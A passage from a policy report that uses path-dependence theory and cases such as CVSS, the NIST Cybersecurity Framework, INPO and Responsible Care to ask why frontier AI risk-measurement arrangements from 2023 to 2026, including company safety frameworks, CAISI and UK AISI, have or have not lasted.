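Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict its final value because the early draws have so much influence. If the first three draws are all red, the urn holds four red balls and one black, and on average it will end up 80% red. If the same three reds come up when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, the average final share of red rises only from 50% to 51.5% (53 out of 103).

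Suppose each draw is a company choosing between two severity scales for jailbreaks. The first two or three companies could determine which scale everyone ends up using, even if they chose it for a trivial reason. A better scale published five years later might get no users.

Pierson borrows four sources of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies. All four could apply to a measurement framework:

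- **Set-up costs.** A company that has built test networks and trained its raters doesn't want to pay for that twice.
- **Learning.** Raters get faster and more consistent with practice on a particular scale.
- **Coordination.** A score is more useful when customers, rivals and governments use the same one.
- **Expectations.** People adopt the scale they think will win, which helps it win.

Pierson argues that political institutions are even harder to change than technologies. Government agencies seldom have competitors, so a bad one rarely loses customers the way a bad product does. Politicians would face the difficulties of switching now, while the benefits might arrive under somebody else. And the people who design an institution often deliberately make it hard to change, because their opponents may soon be in charge of it.

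The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people should rarely get stuck with an option they could know was worse, because investors can make money by backing the better one. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a public institution or raise venture capital to build one. That is a good reply for a constitution or a regulator, but a weaker one for a jailbreak scale, since security companies sell rival ways of scoring risk.

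If Pierson is right, a framework written in a crisis will last if people build things on it while they are still focused on the crisis. A promise that requires nothing of the people who make it gives them no reason to keep it later. If a framework does take hold, its mistakes will last too, so its drafters have only a short time in which they can easily correct them.

### Who has the upper hand, and when

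*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) divides regulation into five stages: setting the agenda, negotiating the standard, implementing it, monitoring compliance and enforcing it. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) lists four things regulation needs: expertise, the capacity to carry out rules, independence from the companies concerned, and representation of the people affected. No single group has all four. Firms know their own business but aren't independent. Campaign groups are usually independent but have little managerial capacity. Governments have authority at home, but they know less about business practice and tend to favour national interests abroad.

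A party has bargaining power at a given stage if the others can't complete that stage without it. For frontier AI, that suggests roughly the following:

| Stage | Who is likely to be strong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Governments, and researchers who find failures | They can turn a company's private problem into a public one |
| Negotiating | Developers and governments | Developers know the models, and governments can threaten to act alone |
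| Implementing | Developers | Only they can change a model or its safeguards |
| Monitoring | Independent evaluators and government institutes, if developers let them in | People trust their results more than a developer's own |
| Enforcing | Governments, insurers and large customers | They can withhold something the company needs |

A crisis briefly gives governments and critics unusual power over the agenda and the negotiation, but developers control the implementation, which goes on for years. The parts of a crisis framework that companies find convenient will therefore probably survive, and outsiders' access will probably weaken unless the founding agreement guarantees it.

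The members of an agreement can also split over how strict to be. In the 1990s, the US Department of Labor brought clothing companies, unions and campaigners together to deal with sweatshops. The talks led to a standards body, the Fair Labor Association. Abbott and Snidal recount that the more aggressive unions and campaigners then left and founded a rival body, and the more conservative companies left and founded another.

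Voluntary bodies are easy to set up. Abbott and Faude's *Low-Cost Institutions* describes a class of international bodies that rest on non-binding understandings and have much simpler procedures than treaty organisations. Such bodies suit a crisis, when there is no time to negotiate a treaty, but their members can also easily leave or start a competitor.

"Regulatory capture" means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because each company has a lot to gain from favourable rules while each member of the public has only a little to lose. On this theory, a framework written in a crisis starts out fairly strict because the public is watching, then loosens with each revision once only the companies still come to the meetings. Capture may also help a framework last, since companies have no reason to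 abandon rules that suit them, so the fact that a framework has lasted is poor evidence that it is good.

Abbott and Snidal think that several competing schemes offer some protection against capture by industry, because if one is captured, the people running the others can criticise it and carry on without it. But they point out that companies can then choose the most lenient scheme. A single common scale for jailbreaks would remove that choice but make capture more damaging. Abbott and Snidal support both points with examples and reasoning, and don't measure how often either problem occurs.

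### CVSS: a new home after two months

In the early 2000s, security organisations rated software flaws on scales that didn't match. Microsoft sorted flaws into four verbal categories, while the CERT Coordination Center, a leading American clearing house for flaws, scored them from 0 to 180. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advise the US president, commissioned a common scale, CVSS, and released the first version in February 2005. CVSS later became the model for the jailbreak scales of 2026.

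The council could recommend a scale but wasn't set up to maintain one. In April 2005 it handed CVSS to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international non-profit association of teams that deal with computer break-ins. FIRST had existed since 1990 and drew members from companies, governments and universities. It had no software of its own to protect, so a software maker and a researcher who found a flaw in the maker's product could both accept it as neutral.

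Few outsiders had reviewed the first version before its release, and companies that tried it soon reported serious problems. FIRST began on a replacement almost immediately and published version 2 in June 2007. Version 3.0 followed in 2015, 3.1 in 2019 and 4.0 in 2023. This process works, but it is slow, with eight years between versions 2 and 3.0.

Meanwhile, other organizations built on CVSS. NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave nearly every publicly known flaw a free CVSS score. The payment card industry wrote the scale into its security rules, so an online shop generally fails its required scan if the scan finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A security team that disliked CVSS could stop using it internally, but it would lose the free scores and still have to satisfy the card companies. These are the coordination effects that Pierson describes.

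Some of the services around CVSS have been less secure. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back its analysis of new flaws, and a large backlog built up. In April 2025 the federal contract for running CVE, the catalogue that gives each flaw its identifying number, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. FIRST doesn't rely on that money, so the scale itself wasn't at risk. But a scale is of little use without money for scoring, and nobody has yet promised to fund the scoring of jailbreaks.

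### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework: from executive order to statute

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a guide to managing an organisation's computer security, began with an executive order. A cybersecurity bill had failed in the Senate in 2012, so President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. It gave NIST a year to produce a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

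NIST asked for public comments, held five workshops around the country and published the framework exactly a year after the order. The framework sorted security work into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and referred readers to existing standards for the details. A company that already followed one of those standards could adopt the framework without starting again.

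Congress then gave NIST's work a basis in law. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of December 2014 made it part of NIST's continuing job to support voluntary, industry-led standards for protecting critical infrastructure. The act did not include the framework's text, so NIST could revise the framework without asking Congress. In May 2017 President Trump's Executive Order 13800 required federal agencies to use the framework. NIST published revisions in 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 revision added a sixth function, "govern".

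President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The cybersecurity framework also began with an executive order and faced a change of party in the White House. By January 2017, though, companies had been using it for almost three years, industry had helped write it, and a statute required NIST to continue the work. The AI order had little of this to protect it. It was also much broader and more politically divisive, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered.

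The framework's success is good evidence about how to make a framework last, but much weaker evidence about how to make organisations safer. Each organisation chooses its own target, and there is no common score or threshold, which makes the framework easy to accept and hard to fail. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had not collected evidence of improvement across whole sectors.

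### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: inspection with a regulator behind it

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That autumn a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

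The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years and gives the plant an overall grade. The team includes engineers from other utilities, who know where a plant is likely to take shortcuts. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives of the other utilities do. They have good reason to care, because a bad accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk.

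Besides embarrassment, utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure. Their mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and has taken the grades into account when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

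American reactors ran at less than 60% of capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it isn't possible to say how much, because the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident and many plants later passed to owners who earned more by keeping them running. INPO and the regulator also both missed a football-sized hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, until workers found it in 2002.

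King and Lenox, following Rees, note that INPO also had advantages that other industries lack. It had few members, and regulation limited the competition between them, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by explaining to one in Georgia how to avoid an accident. Frontier AI also involves only a handful of companies, but they compete intensely, and Anthropic has already kept evidence out of METR's published findings, saying it could speed up other developers.

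### Responsible Care: a code without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in the chemical industry was already falling, and the share with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or the government regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or out of control.

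The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) launched its Responsible Care programme in the United States in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six detailed codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for practices such as having a plan to reduce waste, but set no pollution targets. According to King and Lenox, a company could meet the waste requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of their study it had never expelled a company for falling short.

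#### How the study worked

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of food colouring, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Then, for each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. The difference between that estimate and the factory's actual emissions was its score:

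relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions for its size and branch

They measured this in standard deviations, a common unit of spread, and averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving larger factories more weight. A company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next. They then compared members' improvement with non-members', allowing for each company's size, how dirty it was at the start, how well known it was and how much of its business was in chemicals.

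#### What it found

Members improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year, which would add up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation over six years. The difference was statistically significant.

King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between companies that join and those that don't. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the effect was no longer statistically significant. This test has little power because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

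Another comparison covered total emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once Responsible Care existed, while members' rose by about 2 (0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017). Perhaps the programme drew attention to the companies outside it. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but membership doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

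The gap has other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. They may also have improved in ways that the inventory doesn't record, such as preventing accidents.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, sorts the problems of such schemes into three kinds. "Adverse selection" means poor performers join for the cover that membership gives them, and in 1990 members did pollute more than other companies of the same size and type. "Moral hazard" means companies make less effort once they have that cover. "Free riding" means companies enjoy the industry's better reputation without doing their share of the work. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found similar collective action problems in Responsible Care in Australia.

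#### It lasted anyway

Responsible Care is still running, though it is often described as a failure. The industry had changed it considerably by 2002. In a reply to this research quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification. Basta later wrote in the trade press that the programme's development, with its mandatory compliance and auditing, was "remarkable". King now considers the research a success, and says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, the research directly helped the programme improve.

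The arrangement survived for decades, even though a study of its early years, from 1990 to 1996, found no sign that it made members cut pollution faster. It survived because the trade association needed it, and the association had other reasons to exist. A voluntary AI framework could similarly last because it offers reassurance, even if it doesn't make any model safer.

Outsiders could discover this about the chemical industry only because the law required factories to publish their emissions. No comparable public record exists for the dangers of AI models, so nobody could run the same study on the companies that have signed an AI accord.

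### Six conditions for durability

The theories and the four cases suggest that six conditions help a provisional framework last, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Condition | What the cases show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral custodian | All four had a permanent custodian, but only FIRST was clearly neutral | Fairly good for permanence, weak for neutrality |
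| Steady money | Members' fees support FIRST, INPO and the chemical programme; Congress funds NIST | Weak, since none of the four custodians lost its funding |
| A revision procedure | FIRST, NIST and the chemical association all replaced or extended their first versions | Moderate, though anything that lasts has more time to change |
| Users beyond the authors | Very clear for CVSS and the NIST framework; INPO and Responsible Care mainly serve their own members | Weak as a condition for survival alone |
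| A cost of leaving | Insurance for reactor owners; free scores and card rules for CVSS users; trade association membership for chemical companies | Fairly good, and it fits Pierson's theory |
| A legal or commercial hook | Card rules, a federal order, insurers and a regulator; nothing comparable for Responsible Care in its first decade | Moderate for survival, better for changing what companies do |

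A custodian's neutrality matters less than one might expect. The utilities own INPO, and Responsible Care belongs to a lobby group. In both cases, as with FIRST and NIST, the custodian was a permanent organisation with staff and other work to do. Neutrality probably matters most when people with opposing interests have to accept the same number, as a software maker and its critics do with CVSS. A developer and a government arguing about a jailbreak are in the same position.

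Responsible Care lasted without strong outside pressure, but INPO, which had a regulator and an insurer behind it, seems to have changed its members' behaviour far more. King writes in the article for the Tuck School of Business that effective schemes tend to have outside pressure on their members, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for making new rules. The forum helps a scheme adapt and so survive, while the pressure and checks make it effective.

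It also helps if the conditions arrive in an order that gives people time to find the worst mistakes before much depends on the standard. This happened with both CVSS and the cybersecurity framework. CVSS had a permanent custodian within two months and a corrected version within about two years, and the cybersecurity framework was voluntary for three years before it became compulsory for agencies.

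### The trouble with studying survivors

All four standards are still in use, so they are a poor sample for working out what makes a standard last. Suppose that 90% of provisional standards get a permanent custodian, and that custodians make no difference to survival. About 90% of the survivors would have a custodian anyway, and the chance that all four of these did would be about 66% (0.9⁴). Finding a custodian in every case would therefore be weak evidence that custodians help. To test that, one would need to know how many of the standards that disappeared also had custodians, and people seldom write histories of failed standards.

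Some of the evidence for the theory has the same problem. Pierson cites political scientist Theda Skocpol's count of large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten still had at least 1% of the population as members (0.5% for single-sex groups) about a century later. That persistence is impressive, but the count included only associations that had reached that size at some point.

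The US terrorism alert scale, which failed, offers a little evidence about what makes a standard last. The Bush administration introduced the five-colour scale by presidential directive in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. A new government department soon took charge of it, and airports and police forces across the country followed it. It therefore had money, legal backing and plenty of users who hadn't written it. But officials never published precise criteria for each colour, and the national level never fell below yellow, the middle of the scale. People learned to ignore it, and the Obama administration scrapped it in 2011.

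The colour scale had no neutral custodian and no regular procedure for revision, so its failure is consistent with the list. The failure also suggests that a severity scale must give people information they can use, a requirement missing from the list. Institutional support can't make up for a level that never changes or that nobody can interpret.

### When a poor measure becomes fixed

Success also carries a danger, because what keeps a good framework in place works just as well for a bad one. Users can keep using a number long after its makers have improved on it. FIRST published version 3.0 of CVSS in 2015, but the National Vulnerability Database went on producing version 2 scores for new flaws until July 2022, because so many tools and contracts relied on them.

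A government can sometimes break this kind of deadlock by making everyone switch at once, as in Pierson's example of Britain's move to metric units. That change was relatively cheap, and the main problem was getting everyone to move together. Switching is much harder when companies have built expensive tests, contracts or legal duties around the old measure.

The drafters can make a framework easier to change later. A CVSS score comes with a short code that records the rater's answer to every question, so anyone can see how the rater reached the score, and a small change to the formula doesn't require a fresh assessment. Jailbreak raters could do the same and also keep the evidence behind each answer. A framework could also have each threshold expire on a set date unless the custodian renews it. This would force regular reviews, but each review would also give companies an opportunity to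 weaken the threshold.

It is harder to decide when to tie a framework to legal or commercial requirements. Those requirements help it survive once the crisis is over, but adding them early fixes a measure that nobody has tested properly. Waiting gives the drafters time to correct it, but by then interest may have faded and users may have moved to rival scales. Congress dealt with this reasonably in 2014, when it wrote NIST's role into law but left the framework's text open to change. Frontier AI tests can go out of date in months, so a legislature could likewise name and fund a custodian well before it gives legal force to any particular score.

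## Which frontier AI arrangements have lasted since 2023

Frontier AI now has a short record to compare with those of CVSS and nuclear inspection. Between 2023 and 2024, governments and developers set up seven main arrangements for measuring or reporting how dangerous models are. President Biden's requirement that developers report on their largest models had the most legal force of the seven, and it is the only one that has formally ended.

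### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, to share what they learned with the government and each other, to protect the weights of unreleased models, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-generated sound and images, publicly reporting what models can do, researching harms to society, and using AI to address large social problems. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

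Nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for all 16 companies. Two of the researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, or 76%. Two people answering by coin flip would agree on about half, so the scoring is meaningful but far from clear-cut. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

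The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the September group averaged 45%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven companies got zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.) Scores were highest for labelling, where the average was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or sound got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

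These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company with excellent security would score zero for it if it kept the details secret, even though secrecy there may be wise. The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, whereas King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies like to advertise those anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group did better because its business practices already fitted the commitments.

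When President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, he left the commitments in place. They had no custodian or revision procedure, and no company had to report on its progress. They probably survived because keeping them took no effort, which is a much weaker kind of survival than that of CVSS. The Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 could survive in the same weak way. It now has some dates, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

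### The reporting duty that ended

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had more legal force because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and report how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The department could change the threshold as technology advanced. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Trump took office. Trump's Executive Order 14148 rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

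The reporting duty met several of the conditions for durability. A permanent department ran it, its technical terms could be revised, and it had a basis in law. But the law bound only developers and did not prevent a new president from cancelling the order unilaterally. Unlike the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, the duty had no statute requiring the department to continue the work. The public never saw the reports, so few people outside government had reason to defend the duty.

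Some of the policy came back. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that, 15 months after the rescission, the same White House was preparing to vet powerful new models, largely because Anthropic's Mythos could find software flaws so quickly. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's Executive Order 14409 resemble those in Biden's, though the emphasis has moved from safety to security. The main difference is that developers now choose whether to take part. The government had gone more than 16 months without either order in force, while models improved a great deal.

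### Seoul and the company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

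By December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR counted twelve published policies. Only nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the twenty companies had written down when they would stop developing a model, although all of them had promised to stop if necessary. No secretariat was following up with the others. METR has done more than anyone else to track the companies' policies, but it has no authority over any of them.

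The idea of company safety frameworks has held up better than companies' compliance with them. The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 now give some of these frameworks a legal basis that the Seoul commitments lacked. But companies still write their own frameworks and have changed them repeatedly.

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said its rules for how people use its models would address it instead. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change publicly. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a closely related danger.

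Anthropic's changes are harder to interpret. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy. It dropped its firm commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model, arguing that a careful developer that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful ones. The new policy also introduced regular public risk reports. By August 2026 Anthropic had updated some of its thresholds again.

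One reading is that the developers were learning. They wrote their first policies before any model had most of the abilities they covered, so some early thresholds were bound to be badly worded. All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, as a sensible framework must. Google DeepMind's new threshold clearly added a constraint. Anthropic's risk reports gave METR something specific to criticise, and METR's reviews have been more informative than an untested promise to pause.

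The other reading is that the companies loosened commitments as they became harder to keep. A promise to pause is easy to make in 2023 if the dangerous model is years away, but much harder to keep when competitors are about to release something similar. The timing of Anthropic's security change supports this reading, as does OpenAI's clause about competitors, which lets one company's carelessness weaken another's rules.

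Both readings are probably right about different changes. In the February 2026 revision, outsiders seem to have lost a firm promise and gained better evidence. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the promise under pressure, and nobody can know that now. A developer could make future changes easier to judge by reporting one release's results under both the old and new versions of its framework. If the model passed only under the new version, readers would know that the change had affected the result.

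### CAISI: two new names and a move towards the White House

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within days of Biden's order. It housed the institute in NIST, which already had its own authority to do measurement research, so the institute outlasted the order. The institute became CAISI in June 2025, and then CAISSI after the "Super Intelligence" order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September.

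Its place in government has become less clear. It is still part of the Commerce Department, but ABC News reports that two former officials told the Associated Press its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

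Critics quoted by ABC News worry that political appointees could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Fall, left in July and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting head. In June the centre had no statute of its own, so its existence depended on the Commerce Department. A statute would make it more secure. That month a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding,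 according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### UK AISI: more money but no legal powers

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created in 2023, and it has continued under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". A minister's letter from that year, *Letter AI Security Institute*, said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and leave bias and freedom of speech to other parts of the ministry. The letter justified the change by citing public expectations and growth in the AI abilities most relevant to national security. The narrower remit may also have helped the institute with Washington, where officials associated "safety" with censorship.

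UK AISI kept testing models after its name changed. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had looked for risks in Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them, and that few other organisations had the chance to do so. In mid-2026, UK AISI reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it another £120 million, partly to develop technical standards, but didn't specify a period. Spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%.

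The AI Security Institute's funding has not come with legal powers. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get them, the minister replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That October, Lloyd of Effra answered a question about binding regulatory functions by stressing the institute's commitment to scientific research (2025, *AI Security Institute*). In May 2026, an MP argued that relying on voluntary commitments through the institute was no longer enough, and the minister replying pointed to existing rules and to new powers over chatbots (Hansard).

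| Late 2026 | CAISI (now CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Staff | "Tiny", according to ABC News, which gives no number | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Budget | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million over an unstated period |
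| Leadership | Acting director since July 2026 | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own as of June 2026 | Part of a ministry, with no statutory powers |

The British institute also speaks more freely. At the end of November, it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work for more powerful systems. A government body that can say this in public is more useful to outsiders than one whose findings stay within government.

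The institute has been less responsive to Parliament than to the prime minister. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting it had requested in July was not confirmed until that week. The delay is minor, but it illustrates that the institute answers mainly to ministers. A future government could close it or cut its budget without passing a law.

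### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with the American institute as its first chair. Two months later, a new American president took office who was hostile to much of the previous government's work on AI. The network survived by changing its purpose to focus on the science of measurement, which members could support without agreeing on how strictly to regulate AI. It also dropped "Safety" from its name, as its British and American members had done. All ten members, including the United States, were still listed in February 2026.

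Britain's AI Security Institute took over as the network's coordinator for 2026. The network has since produced testing guidance, a more substantial result than most summit declarations lead to. But members don't have to follow the guidance, and the coordinating institute also has its own work to do. If Britain lost interest, another member would have to volunteer to coordinate.

### How the arrangements compare

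For CAISI, UK AISI and the network, "custodian" in this table means the body that houses or coordinates them.

| Arrangement | Custodian | Steady money | Revision procedure | Users beyond the authors | Cost of leaving | Legal or commercial hook | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None | No | No | Nine later signatories | Very low | No | Never withdrawn, but nobody maintains them |
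| Order 14110 reporting duty | Commerce Department | Yes | Yes | Few | High for developers, low for a president | Yes | Ended in January 2025 |
| Seoul commitments | None | No | No | Four later signatories | Low | Not in the commitments themselves | Twelve policies from twenty signatories by December 2025 |
| Company frameworks | Each developer | Yes | Yes, but the developer approves changes | Few | Higher where law applies | Partly, in California and the EU | In use, with many changes |
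| CAISI | NIST | Small budget | Partly, through renegotiated agreements | Developers and other agencies | Higher since the Fable dispute | No statute of its own | Still testing, but publishing less |
| UK AISI | Science ministry | Yes, for now | Partly, through a revised remit | Developers and outside researchers | Low | No | Still testing and publishing |
| International network | A member institute | Depends on members | Partly, through joint guidance | Few | Low | No | Still meeting, with a narrower purpose |

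The conditions don't predict very well which arrangements last. The reporting duty met more of the conditions than the White House commitments did, yet the duty is gone and the commitments technically remain. A legal basis seems to help only if it is hard for the next government to remove. If it is easy to remove, it may even make an arrangement a more attractive target, because cancelling a legal duty is a visible political act, unlike ignoring an old promise.

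The table also shows that whether an arrangement has lasted depends on the definition used. None of the seven has yet produced a measurement framework that is durable in the full sense. UK AISI comes closest as an institution. It has survived a change of governing party, and other researchers build on Inspect, its free testing software. Inspect may prove to be one of its more durable contributions, since a laboratory that has written hundreds of tests for it would have to redo a lot of work to switch.

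### Did testing survive where rules did not?

In the United States, agreements to test frontier models have outlasted the requirement to report on them. At the end of 2024 the government could require reports from developers of the largest models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test their models directly. The reporting requirement ended a few weeks later. The testing agreements continued, and by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed their own. The people and agreements the Trump administration needed for testing were still in place when Mythos appeared, so Axios went too far when it wrote that the administration had spent its first year dismantling "every meaningful AI safety effort" from the Biden years.

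There are good reasons to expect this. A new government can use a testing team for its own purposes by changing the team's name and priorities, without repealing anything. Skilled staff and secure access to models also take a long time to rebuild, which is Pierson's point about set-up costs. A reporting rule is less useful to a new government, especially one that campaigned against regulation.

But the American centre kept its ability to test partly by giving up other things, such as publishing evaluations of American models. Developers can also still refuse to take part. A government that can test but has no agreed rules may act unpredictably, as happened when officials tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and then forced it offline three days after launch. Testing capacity makes it possible to write sensible rules later, but it doesn't replace them in the meantime.

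The cases are also few and recent. CAISI and UK AISI are the only two testing bodies here with much of a record, and the network is hardly a separate case because it consists largely of such institutes. Both bodies have been through one change of governing party so far, and the next American president doesn't take office until January 2029. If each body had only a 50% chance of surviving a change of government, both would survive a quarter of the time. CAISI's survival may also have depended a lot on timing. If Mythos had arrived two years later, a government looking for savings might have closed a small office that seemed to have little to do.

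## How voluntary measurements become formal standards and law

Testing institutes can show that a model is dangerous, but most can't make its developer act. A measurement gains force when a standards body adopts it, a law refers to it, a government buyer requires it, or a court uses it to decide whether a company was negligent. One document can gain force in several of these ways.

### Drafts at NIST and ISO

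NIST (2026) released a draft of its SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0 on 9 December and asked for public comments. The final version will succeed the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

NIST publishes drafts, reads the comments and revises, which can take longer than a developer needs to replace a model. Congress asked for the AI Risk Management Framework in a law of January 2021. NIST published the first full draft of version 1.0 in March 2022 and the final text in January 2023. If version 2.0 also takes ten months from draft to final text, it will be ready around October 2027, but it could easily take longer. NIST published the first draft of a cybersecurity guide for chip factories in February 2025 and was still only on the second draft 22 months later (NIST, 2026). The comment periods are fairly short. NIST's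 *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) gave readers about six weeks to respond to a guide on technology risk.

The new draft keeps the four functions of version 1.0, which are "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". Under "measure", version 1.0 tells organisations to choose and document suitable metrics, but it sets no thresholds. If version 2.0 doesn't set any either, developers will still have to choose their own.

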